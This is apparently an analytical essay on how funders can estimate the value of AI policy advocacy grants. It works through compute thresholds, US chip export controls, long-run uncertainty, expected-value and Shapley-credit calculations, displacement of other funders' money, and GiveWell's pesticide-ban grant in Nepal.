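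A rough calculation shows who would gain most from this. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 100 billion parameters makes 1,000 attempts at a question and writes 10,000 tokens each time, the cost is

2 × 10^11 × 10^4 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^18 operations.

If these attempts make the model as good as one trained with 100 times more compute, the developer has saved nearly 10^26 operations of training, enough to answer about 50 million questions this way. A company with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass that number and might as well train the larger model. The loophole is therefore most useful to people who need far fewer answers, such as someone with a few hundred questions about attacking a power grid. Many safety advocates worry most about these small-scale, malicious users.

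Ord notes that extra compute eventually stops helping unless researchers find ways to use it, and an attacker also has to recognise the one good answer among 1,000. That is easy for hacking, where the attacker can run the code, but much harder for biology, where checking an answer may take a laboratory. Lawmakers would also struggle to write a rule for compute used after training, because the rule would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain a useful first screen but can't govern what happens after training, which is quite close to what Heim and Koessler said two years earlier.

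### Incumbents, open models and false assurance

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 suggests that the threshold of 10^25 operations mostly burdened incumbents at that time, although critics often say that thresholds protect large companies from small competitors. Of the 33 models above it, from 12 developers, 19 belonged to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some incumbents also fought the threshold, as Google did in Brussels. A rule can still hurt small companies more than large ones, depending on how much compliance costs. The Commerce Department estimated that its reporting rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, the work of two or three full-time employees, which is too little to create a monopoly. A licence that took a year to obtain could do much more to shut out small competitors.

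Developers of open models have a stronger complaint. The AI Act exempts them from some duties unless their model is in the upper tier. In that case, they are supposed to reduce the risks of a model that strangers can copy and alter, which is much harder than controlling a model on their own servers. The harm depends on what regulators demand. Publishing test results is easy for an open developer, but a duty to prevent misuse could amount to a ban on releasing the model. That would be a serious loss to people who think open models spread power and help research, though those who fear that terrorists will download the models would see it as the main benefit.

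Supporters of these policies have similar worries about power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Heim and others, warns that some ways of governing compute could centralise control over an important technology, and proposes restricting such measures to specialised AI chips.

False assurance is harder to measure. Officials who receive tidy reports about the largest models may pay less attention to smaller ones, and they mostly have to trust developers' figures. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent way to verify how much compute a developer used. Epoch AI's estimates can't provide that verification, because those it infers from test scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it puts Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If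 that estimate were too high by the same factor, the true figure would be below the EU's threshold.

Compute thresholds probably do somewhat more good than harm when they trigger reports and tests. They impose little burden, and for now most of the most capable models still take a great deal of compute to train, though the benefit is shrinking. If lawmakers based licences or bans on compute alone, the burden would grow much faster than the benefits, and we would be less confident that the thresholds do more good than harm.

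### Chip export controls

The stakes are higher for the October 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, which people from CSET helped shape. They cover advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who calls the controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime".

There is decent evidence that the US chip controls have slowed Chinese AI companies. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had little reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, but this is weaker evidence because American companies had a lead before the controls and have more money. A sceptic could add that a gap of a few months is a small result for four years of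 effort.

The controls had gaps from the beginning. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay just inside the 2022 limits. The Commerce Department banned the H800 in 2023. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that has received Open Philanthropy grants, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. According to Ansari, these gaps are hard to close because the controls assume that officials can tell who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a dealer in a third country passes it on, and prevent Chinese companies from renting the same computing power abroad, but the rules give them no way to do any of these things.

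The shortage of advanced chips may also have led Chinese engineers to use the chips they had more efficiently. DeepSeek worked hard to get around the slow connections between its H800s, then published its methods, which other companies could copy. DeepSeek might have done some of this anyway, since efficient training saves money.

The two halves of the controls affect Chinese chipmaking in opposite ways. The ban on selling chips helped it by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, though Nvidia had a financial interest in the matter. The ban on selling equipment slows Chinese chipmaking, because factories there can't buy the machines that make the most advanced chips. China had also been trying to replace foreign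 chips long before 2022. Its national chip fund dates from 2014, and American sanctions had already cut Huawei off from its main supplier in 2020. The controls probably strengthened this effort, but nobody can say by how much.

A less discussed purpose of the limits on equipment is to help preserve a single supply chain, to which governments could later attach safety measures. Muehlhauser, who saw both pros and cons in the controls, valued these limits partly for that reason. If China builds its own supply chain instead, the controls will have defeated this purpose.

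The controls have also somewhat worsened relations between the United States and China. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened the controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. The timing leaves little doubt that the ban was a response. It is much less clear whether such disputes make war more likely or an agreement on AI less likely.

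An evaluator must also specify which controls they are judging, because American policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China after the H800 ban. It reversed that decision in July, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

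The latest change closes a gap that let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this overseas access entirely.

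If each release is an equal step forward, a company that goes from releasing every six months to every 12 will take two years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in one. That would be a large effect, but Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound damaging while companies can still lobby against it, and Chinese developers found ways around the earlier rules. The rule is two weeks old, so there are no results to check.

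The evidence so far suggests that the controls delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years and gave Chinese chipmakers a lasting boost. Because much of the harm comes after the benefit, an evaluator who expects the most dangerous AI systems within three years may reasonably support the controls, while one who expects those systems in 15 years may reasonably oppose the controls based on the same facts.

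### Facts, forecasts and values

Disputes over these policies often continue after both sides agree on the facts. More data would help with some questions, such as how many chips smugglers bring into China or how many models pass a threshold unreported. Other disagreements are about the future. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, says that the right policy goals depend greatly on one's view of how the world can get safely through the arrival of powerful AI. It considers three severe dangers: AI takeover, wars that grow out of competition over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power.

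People may judge export controls differently depending on which AI risk they fear most. Someone who mainly fears an AI takeover might want American companies to have a lead, so that they have time to slow down and test their systems, though they could also use the lead to go faster. Someone who mainly fears war has more reason to worry about Chinese retaliation. Someone who fears concentrated power may think that controls add to the danger if they keep the best chips among a few American companies and their partners.

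People also disagree about values, and more data won't settle that. The controls are meant to hold back Chinese companies, which leaves ordinary people in China with worse technology. A funder who values everyone's welfare equally has to count that harm, but an American official may not. Hooker objects that compute thresholds cover future dangers but exempt almost all the models people use now, which already spread falsehoods and reproduce prejudice. Researchers at the AI Now Institute have long made a similar complaint about the agenda funded by donors worried about future dangers.

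The claim that work on catastrophe crowds out work on present harms is partly factual, and an evaluator can check that part. Hooker notes that governments are severely short of technical staff, so an official who reviews a biological weapons test has less time to examine a biased hiring tool. But the AI Act deals with both, and SB 53's whistleblower protection could help expose more than one kind of wrongdoing. If an evaluator found that funded advocacy had taken staff away from consumer protection, the people who care most about extinction might still think it worthwhile. Their disagreement with AI Now would then be about what matters, and a funder ought to say so openly instead of presenting its own position as a technical finding.

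### Simple and complex cluelessness

A more basic objection is that nobody can know the total effect of any large policy, because its consequences continue for centuries. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves separates an easy version of this problem from a hard one.

The easy version is simple cluelessness. If a president signs an order on Monday instead of Tuesday, an official gets home late and conceives a different child, whose descendants might include a tyrant or a great doctor. These effects could be enormous. But we have no more reason to expect a tyrant from a Monday signing than from a Tuesday one, so the possibilities cancel out and we can ignore them.

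We face complex cluelessness when we have real reasons to think that an option will turn out better in the long run, real reasons to think it will turn out worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Export controls fit this description well. Slowing China down and making it self-sufficient are both systematic effects of the policy, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

Some numbers help to show the difference. Suppose the controls do 100 units of good if they work and 100 units of harm if they backfire. Their expected value is

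q × 100 − (1 − q) × 100 = 200q − 100.

In a case of simple cluelessness, q is exactly 0.5 and the expected value is zero, so a small, certain benefit of 5 units is enough to favour adopting the policy. But if the evidence is too thin to support any single probability, and every value of q from 0.35 to 0.6 seems reasonable, the expected value could be anywhere from −30 to +20. Adding the certain benefit moves the range to −25 to +25, so we still can't tell whether to adopt the policy.

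Many statisticians and economists would say an estimate is still possible, because a person who has to choose should pick the best single probability and act on it. Open Philanthropy treated sign uncertainty this way in 2020, when it put a single probability on harm and calculated an average. With 0.475, the middle of the range, the expected value is −5 and the funder should decline. But a probability of 0.505 would reverse that decision, and nobody's evidence about Chinese chipmaking is accurate to within three percentage points. An evaluator who publishes only the −5 hides how easily the decision could change.

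Not knowing a policy's long-run effects is no reason to favour doing nothing. A funder who refuses to support export controls makes it a little more likely that China gets AI chips, and the long-run effects of that are just as unclear.

### Choosing without a clear estimate

One reply is to prefer policies that look acceptable in many futures. Researchers at RAND developed a version of this for long-term planning in the early 2000s. Here is a made-up comparison of export controls with a rule that only requires reports.

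| | Access to chips decides who leads | Efficient training matters more | The US and China could make a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | +40 | −20 | −30 |
| Reporting rule | +4 | +1 | +2 |

The reporting rule does some good in every column, so a cautious funder would choose it without having to say which future is likely. But if the first future has a probability of 70% and the others 15% each, the controls are worth 20.5 units on average and the reporting rule only about 3. The comparison also depends on which futures someone chooses to include. Leaving out the possibility of a deal would make the controls look much better.

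Another reply is to prefer policies that a government can undo. This reverses part of the case for durability, since a funder who is unsure whether a policy does more good than harm should want the next president to be able to cancel it. But a policy that is easy to repeal can still have irreversible effects. If the Commerce Department allowed chip sales to China again tomorrow, Huawei would still have its factories, engineers and customers. A compute threshold has far fewer lasting effects, so the case for trying one is stronger.

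Funders can also pay for information before they pay for advocacy. Take the grant from Open Philanthropy's example, with a 40% chance of 100 units of good, a 20% chance of 100 units of harm and an average of 20. A study that revealed the harmful cases in advance would let the funder avoid them, and the average would rise to

0.4 × 100 = 40 units.

The study is therefore worth up to 20 units. If it detected only half of the harmful cases and raised no false alarms, it would be worth 10. Research on which goals to pursue has usually failed to convince people who didn't already share its conclusions, so 10 may be too high.

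The funder may also lose its chance to influence the law while it waits for the perfect study. If it has only a 40% chance of still being able to influence the law when the study is finished, waiting has an expected value of 0.4 × 40 = 16 units, less than the 20 it could expect by acting at once. The two options are equal when that chance is 50%. The Future of Life Institute faced this choice with the AI Act in August 2021.

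A reporting rule avoids some of this trade-off because the policy itself collects the information. Officials learn who is training large models and see the test results, and can then decide whether stricter rules would help. That works only if the rule lasts long enough to produce reports and someone outside the government can learn from them. Order 14110 did poorly on both conditions because it led to only one survey, which was confidential.

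## Combining the steps into one estimate

A funder choosing between grants has to weigh several uncertain judgements at once. One way to do it is to put them in a single formula:

expected value = (change in adoption probability × expected years in force × expected value per year) − expected backlash cost.

The core of the formula is familiar from advice to donors. Giving What We Can's *Political change* explains that the value of funding advocacy depends on how much good the change would do and how much a donation raises the chance of it happening. The formula's other terms account for repeal, harmful policies, and opposition.

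All the numbers in the following example are invented. A grant raises the chance that a state adopts an AI law from 34% to 40%. The law would last four years on average. Each year is worth +100 units with a probability of 0.6 and −80 with a probability of 0.4, which averages

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 units a year.

Before backlash, the grant is worth

0.06 × 4 × 28 = 6.72 units.

A funder who claimed full credit for the law and assumed it was good would report 4 × 100 = 400 units, about 60 times as much. Taking all the credit inflates the figure by a factor of 17, and ignoring the possible harm inflates it by a further factor of 3.6.

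Now suppose the campaign also adds five percentage points to the chance of a setback worth −100, such as a federal override that removes other state laws too. That costs 0.05 × 100 = 5 units and leaves 1.72. The estimate reaches zero when the probability that the policy is good, q, satisfies

0.06 × 4 × (100q − 80(1 − q)) = 5, or q ≈ 0.56.

A funder who is 60% sure that the law is good should therefore consider the grant, and one who is 55% sure should turn it down. Few people could defend a difference that small with evidence. The other inputs matter as well:

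| Change to one input | Value after backlash |
|---|---|
| None | +1.72 |
| The grant raises adoption by 4 points, not 6 | −0.52 |
| The law lasts two years, not four | −1.64 |
| The law has a 50% chance of being good | −2.60 |
| The law has a 70% chance of being good | +6.04 |
| The chance of a setback rises by 2 points, not 5 | +4.72 |

Even a positive result doesn't settle the matter, because the same money might do more elsewhere.

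The formula also has a weakness. It multiplies averages, which is accurate only if a law's lifespan has nothing to do with whether the law is good. Suppose legislators notice harm and repeal bad laws after two and a half years, while good ones last five. The average is still four years, but the grant is now worth

0.06 × (0.6 × 5 × 100 − 0.4 × 2.5 × 80) = 13.2 units before backlash.

If companies instead get good laws repealed after three years and keep bad ones in force for five and a half, the average is again four years, but the value is only 0.24. An evaluator who suspects either pattern should calculate the good and bad cases separately.

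Funders usually make their claims after a law has passed, when they can no longer use the six-point change directly. If the grant could only have helped, it accounts for 6 of the 40 percentage points in the law's chance of passing, so the chance that the law would have failed without it is 6/40 = 15%. The grant then gets 0.15 × 4 × 28 = 16.8 units before backlash. This is more than 6.72 only because the evaluator now knows that the law passed. Averaging it with zero for the 60% of cases in which the law fails gives 6.72 again.

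### Credit shares

Several organisations usually work on the same law, and their funders may want to know how much of the result to credit to each. Suppose a law needs research by think tank A and lobbying by either B or C. All three do their work, and the law passes.

One way to assign credit is to remove one contributor at a time and consider whether the law would still pass. Without A there is no law, so A gets a credit share of 1. B and C each get 0, because if either had been absent, the other would have done the lobbying. A donor to B might find this harsh, since the law did need someone to lobby for it.

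The other common method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It treats the contributors as arriving one at a time in a random order and gives the credit to the one whose arrival makes the law possible. B gets the credit in the order A, B, C, and C gets it in the order A, C, B. In the other four orders, A arrives after at least one lobbyist and gets the credit. A's share is therefore 2/3, and each lobbyist's share is 1/6.

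| What the law needs | Removing one at a time | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| A, and either B or C | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Both A and B | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either A or B | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the middle row, A and B can each truthfully say that the law would have failed without them, so a donor who adds up the claims in their annual reports will count the law twice. For the bottom row, *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus separately. If either one were removed, the other would still have invented it, so neither gets credit.

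Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that many economists like Shapley's method because it is the only one that always divides the whole result, gives equal shares to contributors who add the same, gives nothing to those who add nothing, and lets shares from separate projects be added together. Serrano also applies it to power in a parliament of 100 seats where a law needs 51 votes. If two parties have 46 seats each, one has five and three have one each, the party with five seats gets a share of 1/3, the same as each large party, because any two of those three can pass a law. The parties with one seat get nothing. Dividing credit by size or by money spent would not reflect this.

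The method also works for probabilities. In the invented figures for the EU's AI Act, funded advocacy raised the chance of an upper tier from 48% to 59%. Suppose that two groups did all of it, and that the chance would have been 53% with only the first and 55% with only the second. Removing the first group costs 4 points and removing the second costs 6, which leaves one of the 11 points unassigned. The Shapley values average what each group adds when it arrives first and when it arrives last:

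first group: (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5 points

second group: (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5 points.

These add up to 11, but calculating them required two extra guesses about situations that never happened. With ten groups, there would be 1,024 combinations to guess.

### Which method to use

For a decision about a single grant, removing one contributor is the better method if the funder correctly predicts what everyone else will do. If C is certain to lobby anyway, paying B achieves nothing, even though B's share is 1/6.

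A credit share can also lead a funder to reject a good grant. Suppose a think tank has finished its research, a law worth 100 units now needs only a lobbyist, and the funder could instead spend the money on a project worth 60. Half the credit for the law is 50 units, so the grant looks worse than the other project, even though paying the lobbyist would add 100. Including the other project in the Shapley calculation corrects this, since the funder's value becomes (60 + 100) / 2 = 80. But the funder has to estimate the counterfactual first, and that estimate is already enough to choose the better option.

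Shapley values are more useful when several funders plan together or divide credit afterwards. In an example that Sempere borrows, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. If each expects the other to choose the joint project, each compares 15 units with 10 and chooses it too, so together they produce 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each gets credit for only 7.5 units from the joint project, so they choose the separate ones. They could also avoid the mistake by talking to each other.

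Shapley values depend on who counts as one contributor, which is one reason *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* is too strong in calling the method "indisputably correct" for cooperative work. If lobbyists B and C merged, their combined credit for the law would rise from a third to a half, even if their work stayed the same. Sempere, who favours the method, gives a similar example. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead to 500,000 extra vaccinations in an Indian state. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the share falls to about 45,000 at $2.20 each.

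A funder should apply a credit share only to a joint total, such as the 11 points for the EU's upper tier, and never to a figure that already describes one grant's effect. The 6.72 units in the worked example are the difference the grant makes after accounting for everyone else's efforts. Multiplying them by a one-third share would leave 2.24, and subtracting the backlash of 5 would then make a worthwhile grant look harmful.

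### Other funders' money

A grant can also change what other funders do. GiveWell, the charity evaluator, calls it leverage when a grant attracts money from others and "funging" (from "fungible") when it displaces their money. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) explains the adjustments with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills. This leads a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. GiveWell has used three methods for such cases:

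- Until about 2013 it counted everyone's costs equally, which gives $10,000 / 1,000 = $10 per life.
- From 2014 to 2016 it discounted the government's costs by half, because the money would have done half as much good elsewhere. That gives $7,500 / 1,000 = $7.50.
- Since 2017 it has counted only the charity's costs and subtracted the lives the government would have saved anyway. That gives $5,000 / 750, or about $6.67.

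The current method measures what the charity changes and doesn't divide credit. A Shapley calculation would average the charity's contribution when it arrives before the government (nothing) and after it (750 lives). The charity would be credited with 375 lives, at about $13.33 each. Someone comparing two charities needs to know that both estimates used the same method, because otherwise the difference between them may come from the methods.

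The adjustments can be large. The method GiveWell adopted in 2017 made one deworming charity look twice as cost-effective as it did when all costs were counted equally, because drug companies and governments covered much of the cost. Against the same baseline, it made the Against Malaria Foundation look 20% less cost-effective, because other funders might have bought some of the same bed nets.

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares a programme of preventive malaria medicine for children in two places. GiveWell puts the chance that another large funder would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It estimates that the programme does about 30 times as much good per dollar as cash transfers in Sokoto, but only 11 times as much in Togo. GiveWell thinks the displaced money would do about 14% as much good elsewhere, so the grant keeps roughly

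1 − 0.20 × 0.86 ≈ 0.83 of its value in Sokoto

1 − 0.65 × 0.86 ≈ 0.44 of its value in Togo.

On those figures, displacement alone would lower the estimate from 30 to about 16, and other differences between the two places must explain the rest. When a reader asked whether the 20% and 65% were arbitrary, a GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked such guesses by looking at whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere.

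AI funders could do the same. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money after five of them turned it down, so a grant to it would probably have displaced very little other funding. Several foundations fund the Institute for Progress, so it might have replaced a missing grant easily.

If the rise from 34% to 40% is the effect of the grantee's work rather than of the grant, the worked example needs an adjustment for displacement. Suppose there was an even chance that another funder would have paid for the same work. The grant then raises adoption by only three percentage points on average, and its value after backlash halves to 0.86 units, plus half the value of whatever the other funder does with the money it saves. But if the evaluator already accounted for other funders in the 34%, adjusting again would count them twice.

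### A published estimate: pesticide bans in Nepal

Estimates of this kind are rare for policy advocacy. GiveWell (2013) found that none of the claims of policy impact it had seen were easy to assess, and that the largest were generally the hardest. It also asked several experts, including Mark Schmitt and Steven Teles, whether anyone had measured the return on a large number of advocacy efforts, and concluded that nobody had.

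Four years later, GiveWell funded advocacy anyway. Its *Considering policy advocacy organizations* (2018) describes a $1.3 million grant to the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, which identifies the pesticides most often used in suicides and asks governments to ban the most lethal. In 2019 Nepal banned an insecticide and the small tablets of a fumigant, which together accounted for about 55% of the country's pesticide suicides.

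GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention*, published in 2021, has an estimate for nearly every term in the formula. GiveWell was 95% confident that Nepal would not have banned the two products without the centre. It assumed that the centre had brought the bans forward by nine years, starting from a default of ten for policy change in general and taking off one because other countries were moving the same way. It expected the bans to prevent about 380 deaths a year, and applied a 30% discount for possible harm to farming. Multiplied together, these give

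0.95 × 9 × 380 × 0.7 ≈ 2,270 deaths prevented, or about $570 each.

GiveWell included more factors in its own calculation and concluded that the grant did about 44 times as much good as giving the money to poor households would have. The calculation has no separate term for backlash.

The harm to farming could be much larger than the 30% discount allows for. GiveWell calculated that a 1% fall in farmers' crop revenue in India would cancel the benefit of a 60% reduction in the burden of pesticide suicide there. Studies in Sri Lanka and South Korea found no drop in yields after bans, but a 1% drop would be very hard to detect. So even in this case, it isn't completely certain that the policy does more good than harm.

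The 95% is based partly on an interview with Dilli Ram Sharma, who chaired the relevant technical committee in Nepal. He told GiveWell that before the centre became involved, pesticide suicide wasn't a major focus for the country and nobody knew which products were responsible. *Impact of pesticide regulations on mortality from suicide in Nepal* (Ghimire, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists an author of the same name who is affiliated with the centre. His account may well be right, but an evaluator would want someone else to confirm it.

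Researchers have since counted deaths after the bans, and the counts differ a lot. In police figures quoted by Ghimire and colleagues, deaths fell from 1,136 in 2019–2020 to 932 in 2022–2023, or about 200 fewer a year. Their laboratory data also imply around 190 fewer a year. *Trends in mortality associated with aluminium phosphide in Nepal after the ban* (2026), a study from the centre, also uses laboratory records but reports a fall from 85.9 deaths a month to 37.0, or nearly 590 fewer a year. GiveWell's estimate of 380 is in the middle. If the true number is 200 and nothing else changes, the grant did about 23 times as much good as cash, rather than 44 times.

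Most of the improvement came from the banned insecticide. The ban on fumigant tablets, which left other forms of the product on sale, seems to have achieved much less, and Ghimire and colleagues found more deaths from another product that remained legal. Our World in Data notes that Nepal's overall suicide rate has not changed. People may have turned to other means, in which case the bans saved fewer lives than any of these counts imply. Alternatively, suicides may have risen for unrelated reasons, which would have hidden the bans' benefit.

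Nobody can make such a count for a compute threshold, so the yearly value is a guess and the formula is easy to abuse. *Technical Support Units*, a critique of a different GiveWell grant, argues that when the stakes are as large as government policy, assuming even a tiny shift makes almost any grant look worthwhile. For example, if a law is worth $1 billion, a $1 million grant breaks even if it raises the law's chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points. An evaluator can't distinguish an effect that small from zero, or from a small effect in the wrong direction, but can at least publish the break-even figure and let readers judge whether it is plausible.

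In 2021 GiveWell recommended about $7 million more for the centre, over five times the original grant, and estimated that the new grant would do about 50 times as much good as cash. It gave the centre a 60% chance of affecting policy in Sri Lanka and Nepal, 50% in the Indian state of Maharashtra and 30% in China. Past results per dollar are an uncertain guide to a grant of a different size. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators often wrongly assume that benefits vary smoothly with the scale of a programme. That assumption clearly fails for advocacy, because a government either bans a product or doesn't, so five times the money won't necessarily produce five times as many bans.

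### Uptake as evidence of skill

GiveWell used the bans in Nepal in two ways. It counted the deaths they might prevent as a benefit of the first grant, and it treated the centre's role in the bans as a reason to expect more success from the second. Funders often confuse these two uses, but uptake can be good evidence of a grantee's skill even when it is poor evidence of the grant's benefits.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a grantee is skilled. Skilled grantees get a proposal of this kind adopted 40% of the time and others 20% of the time. After one adoption, the probability that the grantee is skilled rises to

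0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.46.

The calculation doesn't include how long the law lasts or whether it does any good. For instance, if RAND's staff did get their figure into Executive Order 14110, they showed that they could influence a White House text, and the order's repeal doesn't change that. But the inference still depends on the grantee having made a difference. If the law were equally likely to pass whether the grantee was skilled or unskilled, its passage would not be evidence of the grantee's skill.

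One success is limited evidence of skill because less skilled grantees can also succeed by luck. If a grantee has a 30% chance of being skilled, and skilled grantees succeed 40% of the time and others 20%, their next proposal has a 26% chance of success (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2). After one adoption, that chance rises only to about 29%. A success is more informative when few others could have achieved it. If skilled grantees succeed 10% of the time and others only 1%, a single adoption raises the probability of skill from 30% to 81%.

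Selective reporting can remove most of the evidence about skill. In the earlier example, a skilled grantee has a 40% chance of success per proposal and any other grantee has a 20% chance. If the grantee makes ten independent attempts but tells the funder only that at least one succeeded, the probability that it is skilled rises only from 30% to 32%, because at least one success was 99% likely for a skilled grantee and 89% likely for any other. If the full record shows exactly one success in ten, the probability falls to about 6%.

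Funders create a similar problem when they renew only the grantees that succeeded. If 20 equally able grantees each have a 20% chance of success, about four will succeed. Those four will each still have a 20% chance next time, so the funder will probably be disappointed.

GiveWell had some protection against this, because two of its staff wrote down forecasts in August 2017. Their estimates were 33% and 55% for a ban in Nepal, 5% and 10% for a national ban in India, and 15% and 35% for a ban in at least one Indian state. Only the Nepal ban happened by the deadline. Readers can therefore see the two failures as well as the success, and that neither of them had considered the Nepal ban certain. Skill in Nepal may not carry over to China, where GiveWell expected stronger opposition from industry.

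GiveWell (2026) reviews about $45 million in grants to organisations that help governments run health programmes. It concludes that the grants broadly met their aims, but has low confidence in this because it is hard to know what governments would have done without the help. It plans to rely less on detailed models and to move further towards judging grantees by their track record and relationship with the government.

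Track records also need checking. In an Indian programme that gives iron and folic acid to schoolchildren, the grantee's surveys showed coverage rising by 34 percentage points, while government data showed a rise of 17. Officials praised the grantees, but the grantees' staff were sometimes in the room.

In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt suggest that funders may do better to evaluate advocates than particular acts of advocacy, partly by asking others in the field whom they listen to and whom policymakers take seriously. They admit that people may judge rivals for the same money too harshly and friends too kindly. But this approach can detect skills that don't show up in legislation, such as training people who then do good work elsewhere.

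Funding a skilled grantee can do more harm than good, because skill increases the change in adoption probability, and the formula multiplies that change by the policy's value, which may be negative. If a law has only a 40% chance of being good, each year of it is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 80 = −8 units. A grantee who raises the law's probability of adoption by six points then does 1.92 units of expected harm over four years, before any backlash, and a more skilled one who raises it by nine points does 2.88.

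### What to record

GiveWell's review found that it had no reliable baseline for two of its five programmes, and that some of its predictions were too vague to check. An evaluator of AI policy grants can avoid both problems by adding the following to a scorecard of provisions, deadlines and minimum grades before the outcome is known, and dating each later change:

- the probability of adoption with the grant and without it, and whether "without it" allows for another funder stepping in;
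- the expected years in force, and the next election or review that could end the policy;
- the value of a good year, the harm of a bad one, and the probability of each;
- the setback most likely to follow from the campaign, and how much the grant raises its chances;
- everyone else who worked on the provision, and any money the grant attracted or displaced;
- every proposal the grantee has promoted, including those that failed;
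- who will check the results, other than the grantee and the funder, and when.
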